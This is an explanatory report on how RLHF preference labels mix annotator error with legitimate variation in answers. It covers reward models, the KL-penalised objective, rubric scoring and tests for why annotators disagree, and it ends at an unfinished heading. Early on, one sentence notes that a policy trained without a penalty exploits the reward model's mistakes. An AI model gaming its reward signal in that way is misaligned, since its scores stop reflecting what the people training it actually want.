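# Telling legitimate variation from error when preference data names one best answer

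## Why one preferred answer can mean two different things

A language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Just after its initial training on large amounts of text, it tends to continue a document when the user wants a reply. Developers therefore train it further, in a process called post-training, and one stage relies on people's judgments about which answer is better. The best-known method for this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it to problems that are hard to specify. Nobody can write code that defines what makes a condolence note tactful, but most people can read two notes and pick one.

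When an annotator (a person who labels training data) marks one answer as preferred, the other answer may be wrong, or the annotator may just like it a little less. The usual data format doesn't record which, so training can push a model away from a good poem or moral opinion just as it pushes the model away from a false date.

### How a comparison becomes a change in the model

To train OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to rank several model outputs for each prompt from best to worst (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. Developers often break such rankings into pairs, or collect pairs from the outset. Each preference pair contains a prompt, the answer the annotator preferred and the one they passed over.

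Nobody can ask annotators about every answer a model might ever give, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. This second network reads a prompt with an answer and gives the answer a score. To connect scores with choices, developers usually take the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

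Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of three gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

Then comes the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy because the mathematics treats it as a probability distribution over answers. Training raises the average score of the policy's answers and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

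$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The starting model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model in training is $\pi$, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much one distribution differs from another. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy trained to maximize the score without it ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

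The policy that does best on this objective has an exact formula. For any two answers to the same prompt, the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

In words, the final odds are the starting odds times an exponential of the score gap, after division by the penalty weight. (Notation varies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write $\beta$ for the inverse of this weight, so a large $\beta$ in their survey means a weak penalty.)

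### The same label on two kinds of question

Suppose an annotator sees the answers "Mexico" and "Colombia" and marks "Mexico" as better. If the prompt was "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", Colombia is wrong and training should eliminate that answer. If the prompt was "Name one Spanish-speaking country", both answers are equally correct, and the preference reflects habit or chance. A person can tell the two cases apart by reading the prompts. A reward model reads the prompt too, and could in principle learn to score both answers equally on the open question. But the preference data has the same form in both cases, one winner and one loser, and training pushes the model to score Mexico higher either way.

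A prompt's acceptable set is all the answers that would count as right or reasonable. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has around twenty acceptable answers. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one, Mexico, if "largest" means by population. By area the answer is Argentina, so even a short factual question can have more acceptable answers than it seems to.

A label is an error if it marks an answer outside the acceptable set as better, or if the annotator would withdraw it on reflection, for example because they meant to click on one good answer and hit the other. Under this definition, when both answers in a pair are false, either choice is an error, and the fault lies with the pair. Legitimate variation means differences, between answers or between annotators' choices, that stay inside the acceptable set.

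Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, make a similar distinction but base it on cause. They count labels as annotation errors when they are assigned for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, and they reserve "human label variation" for what comes from real ambiguity and subjectivity. The two approaches mostly agree, but they could differ on an annotator who reads the instructions carefully, doesn't rush and sincerely believes that Colombia has more people than Mexico. None of the causes that Xu and colleagues list applies, but this report counts the label as an error because it rewards a false answer.

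Many prompts fix some parts of the answer and leave others open. One illustrative prompt from Ouyang and colleagues is to write a short story in which a bear visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. A story that leaves the bear at the beach fails the prompt, but the writer is free to choose the weather, the jokes and the length. A preference between two such stories might concern either the required parts or the free ones, but the label applies to the whole answer.

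Prompts with many good answers were already common in 2022. In the InstructGPT comparison data from that year, text generation made up 45.6% of prompts and brainstorming 11.2%, while closed question answering, where the answer must come from a supplied text, made up 2.6%. Post-training has changed since then. Lambert describes a newer stage that uses verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to, say, a mathematics problem. He describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify. If developers use programs to check more of the questions that have verifiable answers, a larger share of the prompts left for human comparison will have many good answers.

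### Seventy annotators against thirty

Take 100 annotators who compare the same two answers to the same prompt. Seventy prefer A and thirty prefer B. The Bradley–Terry formula matches this split when the score gap is

$$r_A - r_B = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$$

Now train the policy with a penalty weight of 0.1, from a starting model that gives A and B equally often. Dividing the gap by 0.1 multiplies it by ten, and multiplying a logarithm by ten raises the odds to the tenth power:

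$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 4{,}800$$

So although 30 people in 100 did not prefer A, the policy gives B only about once for every 4,800 times it gives A. The size of this effect depends heavily on the weight.

| Penalty weight | Odds of A when annotators split 70/30 | Odds of A when annotators split 51/49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 |
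| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 6 × 10³⁶ to 1 | 55 to 1 |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that with no penalty, even a 51/49 split leads the policy to give only the majority's answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) attributes the narrowing of trained models to the same mechanism. In its illustration, an 80/20 split among people produces a policy that picks the majority's answer more than 99.999% of the time.

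Nothing in this calculation depends on what A and B are. Let A be "Mexico" and B be "Colombia", in reply to the question about the largest country, with thirty annotators who got their geography wrong. The odds come out at 4,800 to 1, which is a fine result, because training has nearly eliminated a mistake that almost a third of the annotators made. Now let the prompt be one that Xiao and colleagues use, "Please suggest a drink", with coffee as A and tea as B. The odds are again 4,800 to 1. Thirty people in a hundred wanted tea, and the model has all but stopped offering it. (Very different groups of people can also produce the same 70/30 count, a complication that belongs with the limits of forced choices.)

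The formula describes the best possible policy under the objective, and real training runs usually stop short of it. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the effect, but they argue that it cannot remove a bias in the target itself. The size of the effect depends on the gap divided by the penalty weight, so making the reward model's scores ten times as large is equivalent to making the weight ten times as small. A weight of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores.

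Equal starting odds are also a simplification. In tests on the language model Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers and found that the starting model very often put almost all the probability on one of the two. They suspect answer length is the cause, since each added word lowers a text's probability. Suppose the starting model produces B a hundred times as often as A. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained policy still favours A by about 48 to 1. At a weight of 1, it favours B by about 43 to 1, although most annotators chose A. The penalty therefore keeps the policy near the starting model, which may be far from the annotators' preferences. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) adds the case in which two answers have equal scores. The exponential factor is then 1, so the starting odds don't change,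 and an answer that was rare before training stays rare relative to the common one, however good it is.

### When the 70/30 split never reaches the reward model

The reward model in the example had all 100 votes, but developers seldom have that many for one pair, and they often discard the disagreement they do collect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual judgments behind two datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. They report that until then, public preference datasets either used a single annotator per pair or merged several annotators' judgments into one label. Halpern and colleagues write that in many prominent deployments, developers deliberately take the majority vote and treat the rest as noise.

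A majority vote turns a 70–30 split into the record "A beat B", the same record that a 100–0 split would leave. If A wins every recorded comparison with B, the Bradley–Terry fit keeps improving as the gap between their scores grows, and only early stopping or what the network has learned from other pairs limits the gap. A single annotator's label has the same effect on its own pair, but does slightly less damage across a dataset. If a thousand similar prompts about drinks each go to one randomly chosen annotator, around 300 of the labels will favour the less popular drink. Majority voting on every prompt would remove those labels, which can let a network that pools similar prompts settle on a moderate gap.

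Collecting more votes on a comparison cancels out annotators' errors, but only if the comparison has a true winner. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time, and taking the most common label of three raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Researchers doubted from early on, however, that a true winner always exists. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that its comparisons "do not have unambiguous ground truth", especially when the two outputs are similar, and reports significant disagreement even among labelers who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent.

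Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on majority labels from MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, and tested it on held-out pairs. The model gave its favoured answer an average winning probability of 0.786 on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and 0.798 on pairs where annotators disagreed. When they trained on every individual label instead, the averages fell to 0.669 and 0.663. Using all the labels lowered the model's confidence on both kinds of pair, but made that confidence no better at distinguishing disputed pairs from undisputed ones.

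### Two opposite ways to be wrong

If a developer treats all disagreement as error, the sharpening described above happens on every kind of question. This is useful for factual questions, but it also narrows the model to one preferred answer on open questions. Later measurements confirm that trained models lose variety.

The opposite approach is to preserve every split. Xiao and colleagues show how to do this by replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards the policy for spreading its probability. They choose the term so that the best policy reproduces the reward model's proportions, and a 70/30 split stays 70/30. This is desirable for a choice between coffee and tea, but with the same split on which Spanish-speaking country is largest, the model will wrongly answer "Colombia" 30% of the time.

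Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. When they sorted samples of these disagreements by hand, they traced more than three quarters to things like length, complexity or a prompt with several valid readings. Mistakes and fabrications in the answers contributed to 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. The samples were small and a disagreement could have several causes, so the exact shares deserve little weight. Still, it would be wrong to dismiss all the disagreements as noise, since most have other causes, or to and treat them all as matters of taste, since that would excuse the fabrications. Some are hard to classify as either, such as whether a model should explain how to discipline a pet physically.

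Xiao and colleagues therefore ask for matched proportions only on prompts with no single correct answer, where the reply depends on opinion or preference. Someone has to identify these prompts before training begins, and preference pairs don't show which prompts they are.

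## Deciding which differences between answers are allowed

Before developers can keep variety on open questions and remove it on closed ones, someone has to decide what may vary. People who work with language models already do this informally. Practitioners in *Beyond One Output* (2026) said that factual tasks needed consistency, while creative writing benefited from variety. But sorting tasks into "open" and "closed" is too coarse for training. A mathematics problem has one answer but several ways to reach it, and a model asked for a random number has many good answers but no reason to vary its tone.

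### Eight kinds of prompt

Researchers who study repetitive model output have proposed a finer scheme with eight categories of prompt. They call two answers functionally equivalent if a user who had seen one would find the other redundant, and what counts as redundant depends on the category.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Difference that matters | What anyone can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | "Who was the first scientist to isolate cardiolipin?" | None, though the wording may change | The answer |
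| Many right answers | "Name a Harry Potter book." | Another correct answer | The answer |
| Random choice | "Pick a number between 1 and 100." | Another option | That the option is in the range |
| Problem with one answer | If 2⁸ = 4ˣ, what is x? | Another method | The result and the steps |
| Problem with many solutions | Tighten a loose door knob without a screwdriver | Another solution or method | Part of it, such as whether the tools suit the job |
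| Encyclopedic question | Has any major country brought back the death penalty? | Another factual perspective | The facts, against credible references |
| Creative writing | A love poem in four lines | Tone, genre, point of view, theme or structure | Stated requirements, such as the four lines |
| Advice or opinion | "Should cities prioritize cars or public transit?" | Another viewpoint | Little beyond the facts it cites |

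A functional difference doesn't make both answers acceptable. To illustrate the first category, the researchers give two replies to a question about which project won the 2014 ACM Software System Award, a computing prize. One reply names Apache Hadoop and the other names the Eclipse Project. The difference is functional, but both replies are wrong because the award went to Mach, an operating-system kernel. A developer can use the taxonomy to decide which differences to look at, but has to check separately whether the answers are right.

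### Do people see the same differences?

The researchers tested the scheme on 22 professional data annotators, who judged 105 pairs of answers from OpenAI's model GPT-4o. One randomly assigned group judged redundancy with the taxonomy's definition of a meaningful difference for each category, and the other judged it without the definitions. The two groups' majority votes correlated at 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match, so people seem to apply something like the taxonomy without being told to.

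The researchers then compared automatic measures with the majority vote of the guided group. Three language models judged the pairs using the taxonomy's definitions. Two other measures need less computation but don't take the task into account. One counts the words that two answers don't share, and the other compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

| Measure | Correlation, all categories | One right answer | Creative writing |
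|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet as judge | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Embeddings | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Words | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Embeddings do nearly as well as the judges overall, but poorly on factual questions, where two wordings of the same fact can look like different answers.

The pooled figures are more reliable than the rest of the table, because each category had only 15 pairs and a few judgments can change its correlation a lot. On creative writing, the two groups of annotators had a correlation of 0.61, and disagreement on three of the 15 pairs is enough to lower a perfect correlation to that. Annotators also agreed least with one another on creative writing, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.26 in the unguided group and 0.33 in the guided one (0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement).

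The 0.90 may also overstate how well the scheme works. Both groups went through a training session with a labelled example from every category, so the "unguided" annotators had already seen the taxonomy applied. All the answers came from one model, and the researchers picked short ones to save time.

Annotators labeled 15 pairs for mathematics problems, but the researchers dropped the category after several annotators reported that they couldn't follow the mathematics. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that users care about a second method of solving for x, though the idea is plausible.

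### Asking for the matching kind of difference

The taxonomy's developers also used it to generate answers. The model first classifies the prompt, then receives an instruction written for that category. For a question with one right answer, the instruction allows slight changes of wording but requires the answer to stay the same. For creative writing, it calls for changes in elements such as tone, genre and point of view. The model either writes all its answers at once or regenerates them one at a time.

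The researchers compared this with a general request for "a different response" and with ordinary sampling, where variety depends on the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities from which the model picks each next word. They ran 344 prompts through five models, all from 2025 or earlier, and counted how many of five answers were functionally different. These are the averages for the regeneration method:

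| Model and method | One right answer | Problem with one answer (methods) | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, temperature 1 | 2.11 | 1.27 | 1.40 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o, general request | 2.19 | 1.24 | 2.44 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o, matched request | 1.06 | 1.31 | 3.31 | 3.20 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, temperature 1 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, general request | 1.60 | 1.38 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
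| Claude 4 Sonnet, matched request | 1.08 | 2.49 | 4.62 | 4.11 |

With ordinary sampling, GPT-4o varied more on facts than on poems, the opposite of what a user would want. The matched request reversed this, but it did little to widen GPT-4o's range of mathematical methods, and it can backfire on individual prompts. When the researchers asked Claude to describe a good government in three words, its answers covered about half as much of the embedding space with the matched request as without it. The method also depends on the model first choosing the right category, which the two smallest models did only about half the time (a later section discusses whether models can recognise the kind of prompt).

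Consistency also doesn't make an answer true. When GPT-4o wrote all five answers in one go under the matched instruction, it gave the same answer five times to every question in the first category. On the 50 difficult factual questions that make up most of that category, its accuracy was 28%, compared with 36% with ordinary sampling at temperature 1. The difference is within the margin of error, but accuracy showed no sign of improving.

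### Does variety cost quality?

The researchers argue that the trade-off developers often assume between variety and average quality comes partly from how people measure the two. The trade-off is strong if variety means different words and quality means a reward model's score. Most of it disappeared when the researchers instead measured variety by functional difference and quality by a checklist of three to five yes-or-no questions written for each prompt.

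In one of their examples, the reward model wrongly favors one of two replies to "Tell me a riddle". Both rate "very good" on the checklist, but the riddle whose solution is footsteps scores 0.07 and the one whose solution is a map scores 0.92. That gap is as large as the one from the 70/30 split among annotators, so training on these scores under the same settings would almost eliminate the footsteps riddle.

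The argument holds only in part, because the researchers' category scores show losses that are hidden in the averages. When GPT-4o wrote all its answers at once under the matched instruction, its score on the checklist's five-point scale fell from 4.66 to 3.66 on problems with many solutions and from 4.41 to 3.39 on encyclopedic questions, but only from 4.78 to 4.45 on creative writing. Better measurement therefore removes a good deal of the apparent conflict on poems and riddles, but for a practical problem such as fixing a door knob, a fifth solution may simply be a bad one.

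### Prompts that don't fit

Each prompt gets one category in this scheme. Many real prompts need more than one.

The question "Who invented the radio?" presumes a single inventor, but people credit Marconi, Tesla, Popov and others, depending on what they count as radio. A model that classifies the question as having one right answer will repeat "Marconi" five times. Classifying it as having many right answers is no better, since each reply would then name one person as though the matter were settled. Good answers can emphasise different contributions as long as they are accurate about who did what and when.

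The death penalty question in the table has a similar problem. It asks about countries that reinstated the penalty after prohibiting it, and one sample answer gives Pakistan, which suspended executions in 2008 and resumed them in 2014 without having abolished the penalty. Answers may name different countries, but an answer that says Pakistan abolished the death penalty is wrong.

Suppose a user wants a four-line poem about the first Moon landing that includes the date. The matched instruction for creative writing doesn't mention facts, so a poem dated 1968 could count as a fresh variation. But the date leaves almost no room for variation. The landing took place on 20 July 1969 in Universal Time, and Armstrong stepped onto the surface on 21 July in Universal Time, so a poem about the first step could give either date if it uses the matching time zone.

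Medical questions are harder still. Guidelines for high blood pressure commonly accept several classes of drug as a first treatment, including thiazide diuretics, ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers. An annotator who prefers the answer with the diuretic hasn't shown that the others are wrong. But if the patient is pregnant, ACE inhibitors are no longer acceptable because they can harm the fetus. The taxonomy could place this prompt under problems with many solutions or under advice, and the instruction for advice, which asks for different viewpoints, might lead the model to suggest treatments outside the accepted ones. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* instead proposes judging variation by its purpose: factual accuracy, usefulness to the user, representation of society or safety. This suits the medical case better because at least three of those purposes apply at once, and the framework's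 main warning is that pursuing one can damage another.

### Labelling the parts of an answer

All of these cases become easier if the label applies to parts of the answer. Acceptable answers must all get the fixed parts right, such as the date in the poem, but may differ in the free parts.

This also clears up an ambiguity in preference labels. Suppose an annotator prefers the poem dated 1968 because it has better rhythm. That preference is an error as a label for the whole answer, since it rewards a poem outside the acceptable set, but it may be sound as a judgment of rhythm. With two labels, a developer can reject the date and keep the opinion about the rhythm.

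Several recent systems divide answers in roughly this way. The judge in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) accepts a reply as valid only if it meets every stated constraint and the rule that "real things must be real". For stories, the method measures variety separately, along eight dimensions of content. In *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026), the model must follow all the task's constraints while an outline changes named features such as tone and narrative viewpoint. On a prompt that asked for one popular name, 20 ordinary samples contained 2 distinct kinds of answer, and the outlines raised this to between 18 and 20. Some of the new variety was in language and regional framing, though, and a user who only wanted a name might find those answers redundant.

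Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, showed that a model can treat parts of an answer differently as it writes. They asked for stories in which every sentence began with "Ab", and trained a small added network to choose a temperature for each token (a word or piece of a word). They built the training pairs using both story quality and whether the story followed the rule. The evaluation put following the rule first and used story quality to break ties. The network learned an average temperature of 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 for the rest, and it beat every fixed temperature. A date in a poem would be harder to handle, because it can come anywhere, whereas "Ab" always starts a sentence. A low temperature also only selects the date to which the model gives the highest probability, which may be wrong. On a broader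 mix of mathematics, stories and general requests, a single temperature for the whole answer worked better than one per token, perhaps because it is easier to learn from 4,000 examples.

For training, developers usually write the parts down as a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives the criteria weights, so that factual correctness counts for more than style. Unless the weights are extreme, enough points for style can still outweigh a false date. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, prevent this by sorting the criteria into hard rules, which an answer passes or fails, and principles, which earn between 0 and 100. With $h$ hard rules passed and $n$ principles scored $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, the total is

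$$S = h + \frac{1}{101\,n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

The second term is always below 1, so no amount of style makes up for a broken rule. Suppose the Moon poem has two hard rules, four lines and the correct date, and two principles. A dull poem that passes both rules and scores 40 and 50 on the principles gets 2.45. A lovely poem with the wrong date and 95 on each principle gets 1.94. However, all hard rules count equally, so a fifth line lowers the score as much as a false date, and in a medical answer, missing a word limit would lower it as much as recommending a dangerous drug.

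Separate rules also let a program do some of the checking. One of Liu and Wang's test prompts asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. Their judge counted 16 in one answer and 13 in the other, and chose correctly in all six runs. A rival judge that had the same rule but only read the answers chose wrongly every time.

The rules still have to be the right ones. *OpenRubrics* (2025) takes hard rules only from explicit requests and bans topic-specific details such as numbers and historical facts, so its rubric for the Moon poem could not contain the date. The opposite mistake is to include a precise but unnecessary rule, such as requiring the poem to name Neil Armstrong, which would turn a legitimate choice into a failure. *RubricBench* (2026) therefore rates how rigid a rule is separately from how necessary it is to what the user wants. Liu and Wang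 tell their generator to keep a criterion only if substantively different good answers could meet it. Even so, their rubrics recovered only 31% of the criteria that human experts wrote for RubricBench's general chat prompts, and 47% for its instruction-following prompts.

*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) objects to the whole approach for creative work. Adding up separate scores assumes that the qualities are independent, but in a story, a character's psychology shapes the plot. A rubric also can't reward a quality its designer didn't think of. The team had tried an elaborate tree of annotation categories and abandoned it. These objections are a good reason to judge the free parts of a poem as a whole. They have less force against checking the date separately, except when a poet uses a false date on purpose.

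Preference data can also undo the division. Liu and Wang trained their rubric generator further, rewarding it whenever its rubric gave the annotators' preferred answer the higher score. A tie received no reward, even if both answers were good. Hard rules often leave two answers tied, and their share of the generator's criteria fell from 66% to 53% on instruction-following prompts. Many of the lost requirements were explicit, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and generic qualities like accuracy replaced them. The generator's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred hardly changed.

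## What a forced choice between two answers can and cannot reveal

A developer who has decided which differences to allow still has to work out which kind a given set of votes reflects. In the earlier example, 100 annotators split 70 to 30 between A and B. The usual interface makes each annotator pick one answer, with no way to report that both are fine or that neither is. Several very different populations could produce the same split.

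In world 1, every annotator picks A with probability 0.7. In world 2, 70% of annotators always pick A and 30% always pick B. In world 3, 40% always pick A, while the other 60% have no preference and toss a coin, so half of them pick A.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of ordinary votes can distinguish populations like these, and worked out which extra questions can.

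| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for A in a forced choice | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Two different annotators disagree | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| The same annotator, asked twice, disagrees | 42% | 0% | 30% |
| Annotators who would choose "no preference" | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Average preference, μ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Persistent disagreement, τ | 0 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Share with no strict preference, α | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

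An ordinary preference dataset contains only the information in the first two rows, because nobody can tell which votes came from the same person. The 42% is the chance that two annotators pick different answers (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

### The three quantities

The average preference μ is the share of responses that strictly favour A minus the share that strictly favour B. If people without a preference toss a fair coin, their votes cancel, so a 70–30 vote for A gives μ = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The share with no strict preference, α, covers ties, refusals and pairs the annotator finds impossible to compare.

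Persistent disagreement takes one more step. Give each annotator a leaning $m$, which is their chance of strictly preferring A minus their chance of strictly preferring B. Someone who always picks A has a leaning of 1, someone who always picks B has −1, and someone who doesn't care has 0. Persistent disagreement is the variance of these leanings across annotators:

$$\tau = \mathrm{Var}(m) = \mathbb{E}[m^2] - \mu^2$$

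In world 1 everyone's leaning is 0.4, so the variance is zero. In world 2 every leaning is 1 or −1, so the mean square is 1 and τ is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. In world 3 the mean square is 0.4 and τ is 0.24. Nobody in world 3 prefers B, but τ is positive because people who always pick A differ stably from people who don't care. A positive τ therefore doesn't show that there are two opposed camps.

### Why more votes don't help

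The theorem gives the exact set of explanations that fit a given average preference:

$$\alpha + |\mu| \le 1, \qquad \alpha + \tau + \mu^2 \le 1$$

Neither α nor τ can be negative, so for the 70/30 split α can be anything from 0 to 0.6 and τ anything from 0 to 0.84 − α. These values form a four-sided region, with the three worlds at three of its corners. The fourth corner is a population in which everyone is alike, strictly prefers A 40% of the time and has no preference the other 60%.

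The region of possible α and τ values shrinks as the vote becomes more lopsided. With a 90/10 split, α is at most 0.2 and τ at most 0.36, and with a unanimous vote both must be zero. The region is largest at 50/50, so the votes are least informative about the cause of disagreement on the pairs with the most disagreement.

The first half of the proof shows that no population falls outside the region. An annotator who has no strict preference a fraction $a$ of the time has a strict preference the remaining $1-a$ of the time, so the size of their leaning is at most $1-a$. Averaging over annotators gives the first limit. Since a leaning lies between −1 and 1, its square is never larger than its size, so the mean square, τ + μ², is at most $1-\alpha$. This is the second limit.

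The second half shows that every point inside the region corresponds to a possible population. Suppose μ is 0.4 and α is 0.2. In one population that fits, every annotator prefers A 60% of the time, prefers B 20% of the time and has no preference the rest of the time, so τ is zero. In another, 60% of annotators always prefer A, 20% always prefer B and 20% never have a preference, so τ is 0.64, the maximum. Mixing the two populations in different proportions produces every τ in between, and the vote is 70/30 for every mixture.

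No statistical method can therefore tell these worlds apart using the votes alone, because the votes have the same distribution in every one of them. A procedure that returns "world 2" 90% of the time when world 2 is true also returns "world 2" 90% of the time when world 1 is true. In the worse of the two cases, it must be wrong at least half the time, whether it has a hundred votes or a hundred million. Saravanan and colleagues also simulated 143 populations spread across the region for μ = 0.4, with 100,000 votes each, and the average votes were practically identical.

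### Asking the same person twice

The three worlds come apart once some annotators answer the same question again. Let $p$ be the probability that a given annotator votes for A, coin tosses included. Two votes from that person differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. Averaging over annotators, and doing the same for two people drawn at random, gives

$$D_{\text{same}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[p] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[p^2], \qquad D_{\text{diff}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[p] - 2\,(\mathbb{E}[p])^2$$

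The first terms cancel when one subtracts, which leaves twice the variance of $p$. A leaning is $2p-1$, so its variance is four times as large, and

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

Persistent disagreement is twice the gap between how often different people disagree and how often people disagree with themselves. For world 3, that is 2 × (0.42 − 0.30) = 0.24, as in the table.

If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, τ can be estimated by averaging the product of each annotator's two votes and subtracting the square of the average vote. With few ordinary votes this estimate is too low, by $(1-\mu^2)/n$ on average for $n$ votes. With four votes per pair, as in the MultiPref dataset, the shortfall on a 70/30 pair would be 0.21, enough to hide almost all the persistent disagreement in world 3. Saravanan and colleagues give a corrected version that removes the bias.

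Psychologists and survey researchers have long used repeated measurement in this way. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts their models to data labelling and splits the error in a label into parts due to the item, the person and the occasion. Researchers can separate the last two only if each person labels the item again in another session, because fatigue or distraction changes between sessions while expertise mostly doesn't.

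Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that few preference datasets contain the necessary repeats. PRISM is one exception. In it, they found an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then repeated the comparisons three days later. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

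If people changed sides 32% of the time on a pair with a 70/30 vote, that pair would resemble world 3 far more than world 2. But we can't tell from the study which world its pairs resemble. Its participants judged answers to personal questions, so nobody else voted on the same pairs and there is no $D_{\text{diff}}$ to compare with. Some participants may also have changed their answer to "about the same", which the interface allowed.

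*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) had six annotators rescore some of their images after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.788 with their own earlier scores, compared with 0.673 between different annotators. We would expect this pattern if people differ from one another in stable ways and are also somewhat inconsistent themselves.

### Adding a way to decline

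Asking the same annotator twice still fails to distinguish one pair of cases, world 1 and the fourth corner of the region. The two answers disagree 42% of the time in both, because in both everyone is alike. But in world 1 every vote expresses a strict preference at the time, while at the fourth corner 60% of the votes are coin tosses. A "no preference" option would reveal the difference, since annotators would never choose it in world 1 and would choose it 60% of the time at the fourth corner. The share of responses that use the option is the estimate of α.

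The option can't replace the repeats either. World 1 and world 2 both produce 70% for A, 30% for B and nobody declining.

Saravanan and colleagues turn the two estimates into a rule with three actions. If α is above a threshold, the developer should ask further questions or hold off from training on the pair. If α is low but τ is high, the developer should personalise by giving different users different answers. If both are low, the developer should treat the disagreement as noise and remove it. With thresholds of 0.15, a developer following the rule would remove the noise in world 1, personalise in world 2 and ask further questions in world 3. A developer who collected repeats but gave annotators no option to decline would get a τ of 0.24 in world 3 and personalise, although no annotator wants B. A developer who offered the option but collected no repeats would treat the disagreement in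 world 2 as noise and train away the considered view of 30% of the annotators.

The rule is less convincing as a guide to which differences are legitimate. Suppose A is coffee and B is tea, and everyone in world 1 wants tea three days in ten. Under the rule, this counts as noise, but tea is still an acceptable suggestion. In world 2, the stable minority may be wrong, and establishing that would require evidence about their reasons. They may also be reading the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each annotator could be consistent, and the remedy would be clearer instructions, not personalised answers. Saravanan and colleagues accept this limit. They measure whether differences are stable and leave open whether those differences deserve respect.

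A single "no preference" button also merges responses that have opposite meanings for training. "Either is fine" suggests that both answers belong to the acceptable set, while "neither is acceptable" puts both outside it. One extension of the theorem splits α in two, into ties and pairs that the annotator can't compare. A merged button reveals only the total, and separate buttons reveal each share. The same argument applies to "either" and "neither", so an interface should offer them separately. (Annotators could go further and mark every acceptable option.)

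People also differ in how readily they decline to choose. In the visual quality comparisons for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' use of the tie option ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who used it more agreed less with the consensus. The researchers suspect that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. Repeating a question with the tie option helps because it shows whether the same people call a tie each time.

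How often people decline to choose also depends on the pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks, or 18%, were "about the same". The researchers had picked pairs whose answers differed substantially, so a random sample of pairs might well produce more ties.

### The simulated test

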